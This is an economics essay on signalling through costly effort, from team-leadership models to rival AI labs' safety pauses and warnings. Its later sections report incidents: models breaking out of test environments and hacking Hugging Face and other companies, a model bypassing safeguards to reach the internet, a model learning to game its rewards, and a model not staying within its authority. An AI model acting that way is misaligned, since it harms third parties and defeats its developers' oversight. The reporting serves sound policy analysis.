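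Suppose the follower goes by the lower of the two values implied by the leaders' efforts. A leader who works harder than expected can't raise his estimate, because the other leader's effort still implies the lower value, but one who works less than expected lowers it. Each leader therefore has reason to match the level he expects, unless it is so high that she would rather work less and accept the lower estimate. This gives a range of equilibria. When θ is 3, each leader's effort can be anywhere from 1, which she would choose if everyone knew θ, to 1.62.

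If the follower goes by the higher of the two values that the leaders' efforts imply, no separating equilibrium exists. A leader whose effort is above 1 can cut back because the other leader's effort keeps the follower's estimate up, and a leader whose effort is 1 can raise the estimate by working harder. The table shows these cases and two others for θ = 3. With one leader and two followers, the leader's effort was 2 and the team's total payoff was 9.

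| **What the follower believes if the leaders disagree** | **Each leader's effort** | **Team total** |
|---|---|---|
| The lower value | 1 to 1.62 | 7.5 to 9.59 |
| The average of the two | 1.37 | 8.83 |
| The higher value | no separating equilibrium | – |
| The project is worthless | just above 0 to 2.41 | just above 2.5 to 11.16 |

Zhou prefers the first belief. It gives both leaders some reason to work, and its range of outcomes includes those of every belief that changes smoothly and rises with each leader's effort. The last belief can produce both the best and the worst results in the table, but he finds it unsatisfactory because the smallest disagreement makes the follower's estimate jump to zero.

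The follower infers θ correctly in any one of these equilibria, but only if he knows which one the leaders are playing. If he goes by the lower value and sees both leaders work 1.2, θ could be anything from about 2.2 to 3.6, depending on the equilibrium. A second leader can also weaken each leader's reason to work, since the two share the follower's attention. Under the first belief, the team may do slightly better than with one leader or considerably worse.

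### Passing the example down a line

Zhou's main result concerns who sees whom. The team can form a chain, in which the second worker sees the first and the third sees only the second, instead of having both followers watch the leader.

The second worker now has someone to convince. He knows θ from the leader's effort, but the third worker can learn it only from his. He therefore works 0.54θ where an ordinary follower would work 0.33θ. The leader gains too, because more effort from her now draws a stronger response from the second worker and, through him, a response from the third. She raises her own effort from 0.67θ to 0.73θ. The figures for θ = 3 are these:

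| | **First worker's effort** | **Second worker's effort** | **Third worker's effort** | **Team total** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both followers see the leader** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| **Chain, equal shares** | 2.19 | 1.62 | 1 | 10.22 |
| **Chain, best shares** | 1.72 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 10.72 |

In the equal-share chain, the leader earns 2.41, more than the 2 she earns when both followers watch her but less than the 2.5 she would earn if everyone knew θ. The third worker earns the most, 4.31. The best division of the output gives the first worker about 20%, the second 27% and the third 53%, because workers near the top of the chain already have a strong reason to work.

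The chain's advantage grows with the size of the team. In a team of 100 with equal shares, members who all knew θ would achieve about 2% of the best possible total, and having one leader contribute before the other 99 would hardly improve on that. Zhou proves that a chain with equal shares achieves at least 42%, however long it is.

The leader also has more reason to find out what the project is worth when the team forms a chain. In the team of three, each unit of variance in θ that her research uncovers is worth about 0.27 to her in a chain and 0.22 if both followers see her contribution. It is worth 1.14 and 1, respectively, to the whole team, so she will do too little research in either arrangement.

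Zhou suggests that charities ask donors one at a time and show each donor only the previous gift. To save time, charities could instead ask donors in small groups and show each group only the previous group's total. He leaves testing this to future experiments. His model also excludes crowding out, because it assumes that a unit of effort is worth the same however much the others have done.

The arrangement depends on hiding the leader's effort from the third worker, which would be hard to do. If he saw it, the second worker would have nothing left to reveal and would work 1 instead of 1.62, so the total would fall back to 9. Each link also adds someone whose motives matter. If the second worker enjoys the job more than the third realizes, the third will overestimate the project's value even though the leader's example was accurate, and he can't check his estimate against her effort.

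### Leading the same people again

A leader who will work with the same team for years could also be believed because of her reputation. Hermalin (2007), in *Leading for the long term*, extended his theory to a repeated setting. He later wrote of that work that the leader would want a reputation for always reporting her information honestly, if she could get one.

Whether she could keep it depends on how much she cares about the future. Take the team of three with a project worth either 2 or 3 each year, at even odds. Suppose the followers learn the true value at the end of the year and never again believe a leader who has lied. When the value is 2, she gains about 0.44 by claiming 3. If they stop believing her, she can still lead by example, but when the value is 3 she has to work 1.61 instead of 1, which leaves her 0.19 worse off. This happens in half of all years, so being believed is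 worth only about 0.09 a year to her. She does better by being honest only if she values next year's earnings at more than about 83% of this year's. This calculation is not Hermalin's, but it suggests that a leader whose example works well has less to lose by lying.

The followers may not want her to have such a reputation either. If they trust her word, she doesn't put in extra effort to be believed, and the team's total in a good year is 7.5 instead of about 8.5.

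A leader also needs time to build a reputation, and may not get it if followers can leave. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies repeated games that players' actions can end. The possibility of exit can prevent a long-lived player from building a reputation at all, and little can be concluded about the outcome without strong assumptions about how exit works. A leader whose team breaks up after one bad year may never have the chance to show that she was honest about that year.

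### Paying for honest reports

Teams that can write contracts have an alternative to signalling. In *How to share it out*, Alex Gershkov, Jianpei Li and Paul Schweinzer design a contract that divides the team's output partly by a rough ranking of effort. The leader announces θ, everyone works, and the worker who ranks first gets a larger share than the others. The size of the shares depends on the announcement and the actual output.

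Their own example uses the same cost of effort as the team of three, x²/2. Suppose the ranking is accurate enough that a member who works twice as hard as each of the other two comes first two times in three. If θ is 3 and the leader says so, each member works 3, the best level for the team. The output is 27, of which the top-ranked member gets 18 and the others 4.5 each. Since each is equally likely to come first, each expects to receive 9 and bears a cost of 4.5.

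If the leader claims 6, the followers believe her and work 6 each. In the earlier game she would have worked 1 and benefited from their effort. Under this contract, her claim also raises the gap between first prize and the other prizes from 13.5 to 67.5, if she works as hard as the rest. That gap is large enough that working 6 is best for her too. She expects a third of an output of 54, or 18, and her effort costs her 18, so she ends up with 0 instead of 4.5.

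Whatever value a the leader announces, the prizes give her an incentive to exert effort a herself. Her expected payoff is therefore θa − a²/2, which is greatest when a equals θ. Her announcement in effect sets one effort level for the whole team, including her, and she does best by announcing the true value. The total is 13.5, compared with 9 when she leads by example.

The contract still works when the leader's information is imprecise, and a version of it works when every member holds part of the information. It does need the ranking, and the less accurate the ranking is, the larger the first-ranked worker's share has to be. If a worker's chance of ranking first were only proportional to effort, the first-ranked worker would have to receive the entire output. If the ranking were even less accurate, the others would have to pay in.

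The contract also needs a shared output to divide and someone to enforce the division. A team or a partnership may have both, but donors to a charity have neither.

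## Could a safety measure tell rival AI labs what its developer knows?

The companies competing to build advanced AI, usually called labs, have no shared output to divide, so they can't use a contract like Gershkov and colleagues'. A lab that learns something worrying about its own systems can only warn its rivals or take a visible, costly safety measure, such as delaying a release or moving computing power from building more capable models to testing the ones it has.

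The theory of leading by example implies that a safety measure should convince rivals more than a warning. But labs compete with each other, unlike the team members in Hermalin's model. A lab that holds back may lose customers or its technical lead to the rivals it hopes to influence.

### A game between two labs

A small invented game, adapted from the give-or-keep game, illustrates what competition changes. Its numbers do not estimate any real cost or risk.

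Two labs each decide whether to take a safety measure that costs c = 4. Each measure taken reduces a danger that both labs face, and the reduction is worth b to each of them. The value of b is 0, 3 or 10 with equal odds, and only one of the labs knows which. A lab that takes the measure also loses an amount g, its competitive loss, to the other lab. If x_i is 1 when lab i takes the measure and 0 when it doesn't, and x_j is the same for the other lab, lab i earns

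b(x_i + x_j) − (c + g)x_i + g·x_j.

The informed lab chooses first, and the rival sees its choice. If g were 0, this would be the Nottingham game with a higher maximum return, since 3 and 10 are 0.75 and 2.5 times the cost of the measure.

Suppose g is 2, so that the measure costs a lab a total of 6. If b is 10, the informed lab adopts it whatever the rival does. If b is 3, the lab loses 3 by adopting it alone. But if the rival copies it, the lab gains another 3 in safety and wins back the 2 it lost to the rival, so it ends up 2 ahead. If b is 0, the lab loses 4 even when the rival copies. So if it expects the rival to copy, the informed lab adopts the measure when b is 3 or 10. A rival that sees the measure can then expect b to be 6.5 on average, which is more than the 6 that copying would cost, so it copies. Without the informed lab's example, the rival would have expected b to be 4.33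 and would not have adopted the measure.

With g at 3, the measure costs 7, so an average b of 6.5 is no longer enough to make the rival copy it. Both labs then act partly at random. When b is 3, the informed lab acts with probability 3/4, so b averages exactly 7 across the cases where it acts. The rival copies the measure with probability 2/3. The table also includes two higher values of g.

| | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 5 | g = 7 |
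|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full cost of the measure to a lab** | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| **Informed lab acts when b is 3** | always | 3 times in 4 | 1 time in 6 | never |
| **Informed lab acts when b is 10** | always | always | always | never |
| **Chance that b is 10 if the lab acts** | 50% | 57% | 86% | – |
| **Rival copies the measure** | always | 2 times in 3 | 3 times in 4 | – |
| **Average joint earnings** | 12 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 0 |
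| **Average joint earnings if both know b** | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0 |

A larger competitive loss makes the measure better evidence of danger, because a lab that knows the danger is moderate acts less often. But the rival needs better evidence, because it loses more by copying. Once g passes 6, the rival would not copy even if it were certain that b was 10. The informed lab foresees this and does nothing, although each lab would earn 16 if both acted. So competition reduces the rival's willingness to respond to the measure much more than it reduces what the rival can learn from it.

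The competitive loss g also deters lying less than its size suggests. If a lab takes the measure when b is 0 and its rival is misled into taking it too, the lab regains g. The lab therefore loses only c from a successful false alarm, however large g is.

That makes c important, and some labs may give up little by adopting the measure, perhaps because their next model was going to be late anyway. Suppose the informed lab gives up only 1 in total, while the rival still loses 6 by copying and the informed lab still gains 2 when it does. A false alarm that the rival copies now leaves the informed lab ahead by 1. If the informed lab adopted the measure every time, the rival would learn nothing from it and would ignore it. In equilibrium, the informed lab raises a false alarm one time in six when b is 0, and the rival copies only half of the measures it sees, including half of those that respond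 to the greatest danger. The rival loses as much by copying as it did when g was 2 and it copied every time. It copies less often now because the informed lab gives up less, which makes the measure less trustworthy.

### Why rivals suspect a warning

In the Tilburg experiments, cheap talk could work in theory because a leader with a worthless project had nothing to gain by praising it. But a lab competing with others gains g if a frightened rival slows down, even when the lab knows there is no danger. Whatever the informed lab knows, it wants the rival to take the measure, so by Sobel's rule its warnings can't change what the rival does.

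*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, considers two competing labs that each have a private early warning system, meaning tests meant to detect a serious danger before it causes harm. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. The paper argues that evidence of an imminent risk won't lead to collective action if rivals suspect that it exaggerates the risk, and that racing makes warnings look manipulative.

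The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even compelling warnings then fail to trigger a joint response. The two-lab game has a crude version of this trap, since at g = 7 a rival does nothing even when it is certain of the worst case.

The second result is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. In an invented example, a test raises an alarm 80% of the time on a dangerous system and 10% of the time on a safe one, and the system is equally likely to be either. A rival that knows the lab ran only one test should put the chance of danger at 89% after an alarm. If the lab could have run ten such tests and shown only the worst result, a safe system would produce at least one alarm 65% of the time, so the same alarm should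 raise the rival's estimate only to about 61%. Sobel's unravelling argument doesn't help here, because a rival that doesn't know how many tests a lab ran can't tell what the lab has left out.

According to the paper, rivals must be close to verifying the evidence themselves for a warning to be as credible as possible. A plausible reason is that a lab that exaggerates to such a rival will soon be caught. The paper also assesses how well current early warning systems resist strategic use, and it offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case about scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and scheming is when an AI system secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

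Near-verification is awkward in a race because the rivals best able to check a warning are probably those that can build similar systems themselves, and these close competitors also have the most to gain by ignoring it.

### When restraint looks like strength

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what happens when competitors learn each other's capabilities. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each starts with a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. Losing to a rival that deploys successfully is better than a disaster but worse than winning. The gap between winning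 and losing is called enmity, η.

They compare three situations, in which neither state knows either capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. When each knows only its own, the more capable state chooses more safety, because it can give up some speed and still expect to win. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and all capabilities up to some limit are equally likely, each state chooses safety of x/(1 + η), up to the maximum of 1.

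States in the model don't see each other's safety levels. If a rival could see a state's safety level, it would learn about that state's capability. With η at 0.9, for example, a safety level of 0.5 implies a capability of 0.95. But the state that chose that level may know no more about the danger than its rival does.

The rival's next move depends on how close it is to the leader. When both capabilities are public and the better performer always wins, the leader's safety is the gap in capability divided by η, again up to 1, and the laggard's safety is (1 − η) times the leader's. The following figures apply these formulas to a leader with a capability of 0.95 and two rivals.

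| | Rival at 0.90 | Rival at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's safety when capabilities are private** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Rival's safety when capabilities are private** | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| **Leader's safety when both are public** | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| **Rival's safety when both are public** | 0.01 | 0.10 |

If the leader's caution reveals its capability and both labs can then choose again, a distant rival stops competing and the race becomes safe. A close rival sees that it could win, and both labs cut safety to almost nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is more dangerous when labs know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, but only if a small lead nearly decides the winner. When luck matters more, cutting safety gives less of an advantage, and knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer on balance. In their model, the race is often safest when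 no lab knows any capability, including its own.

Rivals may therefore read an AI lab's pause as a sign that the danger is serious, or as a sign that the lab is so far ahead that waiting does it little harm. The two-lab game gives some idea of how easily the second reading can undermine the first. Suppose g is 2 again, and a share w of informed labs are so far ahead that they lose only 1 in all by taking the measure. These labs act even when b is 0, since they still gain 1 if the rival copies a false alarm. The average b when a lab takes the measure is then 13/(2 + w), which falls below 6, the amount the rival loses by copying, once w exceeds one sixth. Above that share, the rival no longer copies every measure, even though most of the labs taking it have good reason to worry.

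Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate the danger of displaying strength. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the United States would conclude it was hopelessly behind. American officials believed the Soviet Union was ahead but couldn't see by how much, and they responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the American total exceeded 1,000. The Soviet Union also launched the first satellite in 1957. Nobody could dispute that demonstration, which revealed a small gap, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

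Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that the missile build-up might not have happened if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims. It could not have done so, because the claims were false. These cases show that the mechanism is possible, but each has other explanations. None involves a state that slowed down, so they are relevant to a pause only for what it reveals about capability.

So far, the model has assumed that only the winner's safety matters. If both states' conduct contributes equally to the risk, caution becomes a public good. When neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, each then chooses only 55% as much safety as before, provided that neither was already at the maximum.

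### Whether rivals can see that a lab has stopped

A lab's restraint can't influence rivals who don't know about it, and rivals can't see most of what a lab does before it releases a model. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine that problem. In both, every firm knows how the risk of disaster rises with capability, so a firm that stops reveals nothing about risk. The firms are uncertain only about what their rivals are doing.

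*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at each moment how fast to develop, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace below their top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves, which means advancing no faster than safety does.

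What they do depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh use an example in which profits grow at a rate of 2 as a firm's own capability rises and fall at a rate of 1 as its rival's does, the discount rate is 3, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes, is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety, their theorem gives two cutoffs:

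- Below a hazard of 0.5, firms cannot sustain pacing.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above 1, racing is no longer an equilibrium and pacing is.

If one lab did know the hazard and the other didn't, a credible signal would matter most when it moved the rival's estimate past one of these cutoffs. In the middle range, better information would still not be enough, because both firms could agree that pacing is better for them and go on racing. Racing is the best reply to a rival who races. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a leader with a small head start who slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. Slowing down costs the leader only about 1.5%, but the leader gains nothing in return if the rival ignores the slowdown.

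They then suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. One firm can now race while appearing to pace itself. The other firm starts racing too when it finds out, but by then the first has built a lead that it keeps.

With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same figures, pacing forever is worth 0.400 per unit of initial profit. A cheat gets only 0.345 if the rival detects the cheating at once, so it has no reason to try. If the rival never detects it, the cheat gets 0.417. This calculation applies the paper's formula to a simpler case than the one plotted there. Pacing breaks down when detection takes long enough for the cheat to build a lead that raises its profit by about 36% over what it would earn if the two were level.

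Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. They suggest an "embedded evaluator", an outside body that tracks a lab's internal research, such as METR, an organization that tests AI models. Their reasoning also applies to a pause used as a signal. A lab that delays a release while still building in private gives up less than it seems to, much like the lab in the two-lab game that gave up only 1 by adopting its measure. Rivals who suspect this will discount the delay, even if the lab is honest.

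The earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can't start again and that its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. When rivals learn at once, the firms always stop before the danger outweighs the gain from being further ahead. When rivals learn slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The firm that stops first loses during the delay both because its rival pulls ahead and because the rival's progress keeps increasing the danger.

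With fast news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would rather stop only after confirming that the other has. Greater openness can therefore backfire, as Fudenberg and Koh show by adding doubt about whether the rival is rational or a type that never stops. If the firms have little trust that their rival is rational, they race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In between, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria. A moderate improvement in detection can then eliminate the immediate-stopping equilibrium, because firms lose less by waiting for confirmation. A further improvement restores it.

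In one of their examples, rivalry delays stopping even when news is immediate. The firms divide a prize that grows with capability at a rate of 0.3. If capability doesn't affect their shares, both stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If a more capable firm gets a larger share, with a sensitivity of 1, they may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8. A firm that privately knew the hazard would presumably stop later in the second case, so its stop would indicate a greater hazard. Similarly, in the two-lab game, labs facing more competition act less often, and their actions are stronger signals.

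### When believing the warning changes nothing

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that the problem is how the competitors behave, and that convincing people of the danger does not solve it. Tan models a race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do. The winner takes nearly everything, but a failure ruins winner and loser alike. Tan argues that, under these conditions, the size of the shared disaster does not affect either side's decision.

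In a simplified version of the reasoning, the first lab to deploy has an even chance of winning a prize of 10 and an even chance of causing a disaster in which both labs lose D. A lab that deploys first can expect 5 − D/2. If it waits, the rival deploys and the lab can expect −D/2. Deploying is better by 5, however large D is. A "warning shot", a smaller disaster that shows how bad things could get, might therefore persuade both labs that D is enormous without changing what either does. Tan concludes that such events will fail to slow the race, because the winner still takes all.

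The argument depends on the assumption that waiting does not affect the rival. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival will also wait if the lab does, in which case neither gets the prize and there is no disaster. Waiting is now better whenever D exceeds 100. The size of the disaster matters again once there is some chance that the rival will copy the lab's restraint, and a convincing safety measure is supposed to create that chance. Tan justifies the assumption by modelling a race already underway, in which rivals accelerate by default, and contrasts this with a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon on the choice to enter a race. They find that cooperation can be stable if the cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

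Fudenberg and Koh also support the view that a shared disaster can restrain firms, because in their models a firm that stops can expect its rival to stop in turn. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether rivals respond to each other, which may differ between stages of a race. In either case, a lab needs to communicate how much a safety measure would reduce the danger, which is b in the two-lab game. If a lab convinces its rival that the danger is terrible but unavoidable, b is still zero and the rival has no reason to act.

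In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how far rivals would follow if they did respond. Three labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Faster research wins a larger part of a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe in which every lab would lose its stake. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs get through the final, most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would lengthen that period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

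The results depend on assumed inputs, several of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as a scenario. But they help to show why a lab that understands the danger might still race. At the racing speed, another month's delay would cut the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points, but each lab bears only a third of that. If this and impatience were the labs' only reasons to race, Gan finds that they would slow down as soon as a month's delay cut the hazard by more than 0.75 points. The rest of the gap between 0.75 and 8.3 points must come from the contest for the prize.

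When one of these labs adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. The rivals already know the hazard, so they learn nothing from its example. Gan also finds that a rival's response depends on how the labs divide the prize and may not reinforce restraint.

Tan and Gan both propose weakening the competition between labs. Tan suggests sharing the prize and making labs legally liable for unsafe deployment. In Gan's model, labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Either change would in effect lower g in the two-lab game, making a rival more willing to act on a warning it already believed.

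### People in a laboratory race

The formal models assume that firms calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race in pairs, each playing a company that develops a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 units more per round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each additional round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared the prize.

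A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

At the highest maximum, the payoffs gave players good reason to match each other. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would each end with 59 units. One who always chose unsafe development against a safe opponent would expect only about 12, because the prize would probably be lost. But against an opponent who always chose unsafe development, playing safe would earn about 5, and joining in about 7. (These sums compare only players who never change their approach.)

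Participants often chose unsafe development in all three treatments. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The other findings came from exploring the data afterwards. The odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more, while those in the lead tended to be more careful.

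The results fit the claim that competition weakens the response to danger, but the experiment did not test signalling, because neither player knew more about the risk than the other. Both knew the maximum, and each could see the other's choices, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The risk was "private" only in that each player bore it alone, so one player's safe choices did not protect the other. The other player also learned nothing about the danger from those choices. Players who matched each other's choices must have had other reasons, such as keeping up with a competitor or returning a favour.

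The same game could test whether playing safely conveys information. The experimenters could tell one player which of the three maximum risks applied and the other only the odds, then compare these pairs with pairs in which both knew, as at Nottingham. Players who were ahead in the race played more safely, so if players could not see each other's positions, a run of safe choices might mean that the risk was high, or only that the player making them was winning.

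## What labs' costly acts in 2025 and 2026 revealed

Observers of real AI labs had a similar difficulty in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training and held back models, citing safety. What a rival could learn from these acts depends on what the lab knew that others didn't, what it gave up, who could check, and what else it stood to gain.

CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defined a costly signal as any statement or action that leaves the sender worse off if she backs out of it, and described four kinds. The last column below adds acts by AI labs in 2026, which fit these kinds only approximately.

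| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | CSET's examples | Acts by labs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | When she breaks a public promise | Public commitments to test models | Anthropic's pledge to pause, until it withdrew it |
| **Sunk costs** | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | OpenAI's two-week training pause |
| **Installment costs** | Later, and repeatedly | Continuing verification of AI systems | Giving outside evaluators lasting access |
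| **Reducible costs** | At the start, with some of it recoverable | More interpretable models | Safeguards that later models can reuse |

CSET asked how governments and companies can show their intentions. A lab can show its intentions without revealing what it knows. If it spends heavily on safety, rivals may conclude that it is careful but learn nothing about how dangerous the technology is. They have no reason to change their own plans until they learn about the danger.

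### Pauses after an incident

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding it, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

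Rivals learned little about the danger from the two-week pause that they had not already learned from the attack. A lab that privately thought the attack a fluke would also have paused, because it had to repair its test systems and reassure worried staff. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If labs would have paused whatever they believed about the danger, the pause is a case of pooling.

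Anthropic's pause was similar. On 30 July the company reported that its Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during outside tests, and a few days later the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and that most reinforcement learning had resumed. Anthropic had little private knowledge to pass on, and later admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

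News of an incident influenced a rival lab more clearly than any pause did. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, Anthropic began reviewing its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure. The earliest incident it found dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI needed no costly act to be believed, because Hugging Face had seen the intrusion and few companies would invent such a story about themselves. The news was also useful to a lab running similar tests on similar models.

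Some disclosures were less voluntary. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

OpenAI delayed training again in September after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Outsiders might otherwise never have heard of the incident, so OpenAI's account gave them new information. The delay gave that account a little more weight, since a lab is unlikely to stop its most valuable training over something trivial.

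### Acts on private test results

OpenAI came closer to leading by example with Astra, its next major model. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August OpenAI slowed the model's release because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyberattack ability in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had previously slowed the release of one of its own models for that reason.

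OpenAI published some of its evidence on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen older test problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Rivals could now compare the act with this evidence, although all of it came from OpenAI. They couldn't tell how much OpenAI had given up, because they didn't know when it had originally meant to release the model.

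Astra's ability to break into protected systems made it dangerous but also valuable, because it could help the systems' owners find weak points before attackers did. OpenAI planned to offer this ability to selected security testers. A rival could therefore take the delay as a sign of the model's danger or of its value.

Anthropic probably learned little from it either way. It had called its Mythos model too dangerous for the public in April and held it back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that holding it back probably lost the company a large part of a lead of several months. When labs are only months apart, each is likely to discover the same dangers at about the same time, so the others can learn little from the leader's example.

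OpenAI's next decision was harder to dismiss as advertising. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had called the previous Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task, that model never did so, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs. A company gains little by admitting that a successor to its best-behaved model can't be trusted, and it loses sales by holding the model back. But the decision came within days of the September incident, so OpenAI may also have been protecting its reputation.

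Anthropic had acted on private findings earlier in the year, out of its rivals' sight, and described these actions in its post of 31 August. In February it threw away three days of Mythos training after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. A rival that hears of a sacrifice months later may think better of the lab, but the rival has already made its own choices for those months.

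### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's argument, which Axios quoted in part, concerned a developer that pauses alone to add safety measures, like a lab in the two-lab game whose rival does not copy it. Semafor reported at the time that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

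The old pledge would have made a pause easier to interpret. Anthropic had said beforehand what condition would make it stop, whatever its rivals did, so a pause would have meant that condition had been met. Under the new policy, rivals could also take a pause to mean that Anthropic thinks it is well ahead.

The timing may also have been informative. Anthropic dropped the promise in the same month that it rolled back Mythos's training and began holding the model back. A promise to pause becomes harder to keep as the condition that triggers it gets closer, so a suspicious rival could have inferred that Anthropic expected to have to pause. There is no direct evidence for this, and competition explains the change just as well.

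Three OpenAI researchers described the underlying problem in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). They expected companies to take precautions more readily if they were confident that competitors would do the same, and they recommended that companies be open about how much they spend on safety. One of the three, Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

### The November delay and its critics

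Anthropic's clearest act on its own judgement was to delay its next model's pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. On 30 November Amodei announced that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

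Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, which had been examining Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). At the old pace, six weeks of that progress would have taken more than eleven weeks. Anthropic lost less than that because smaller research runs continued and would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

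Security against theft is a weak signal that a lab thinks its model is dangerous. A lab would guard its most valuable property even if it thought the model harmless, and much of the benefit goes to the lab. The alignment work is closer to a public good, but Anthropic did not say how it divided the six weeks between security and alignment.

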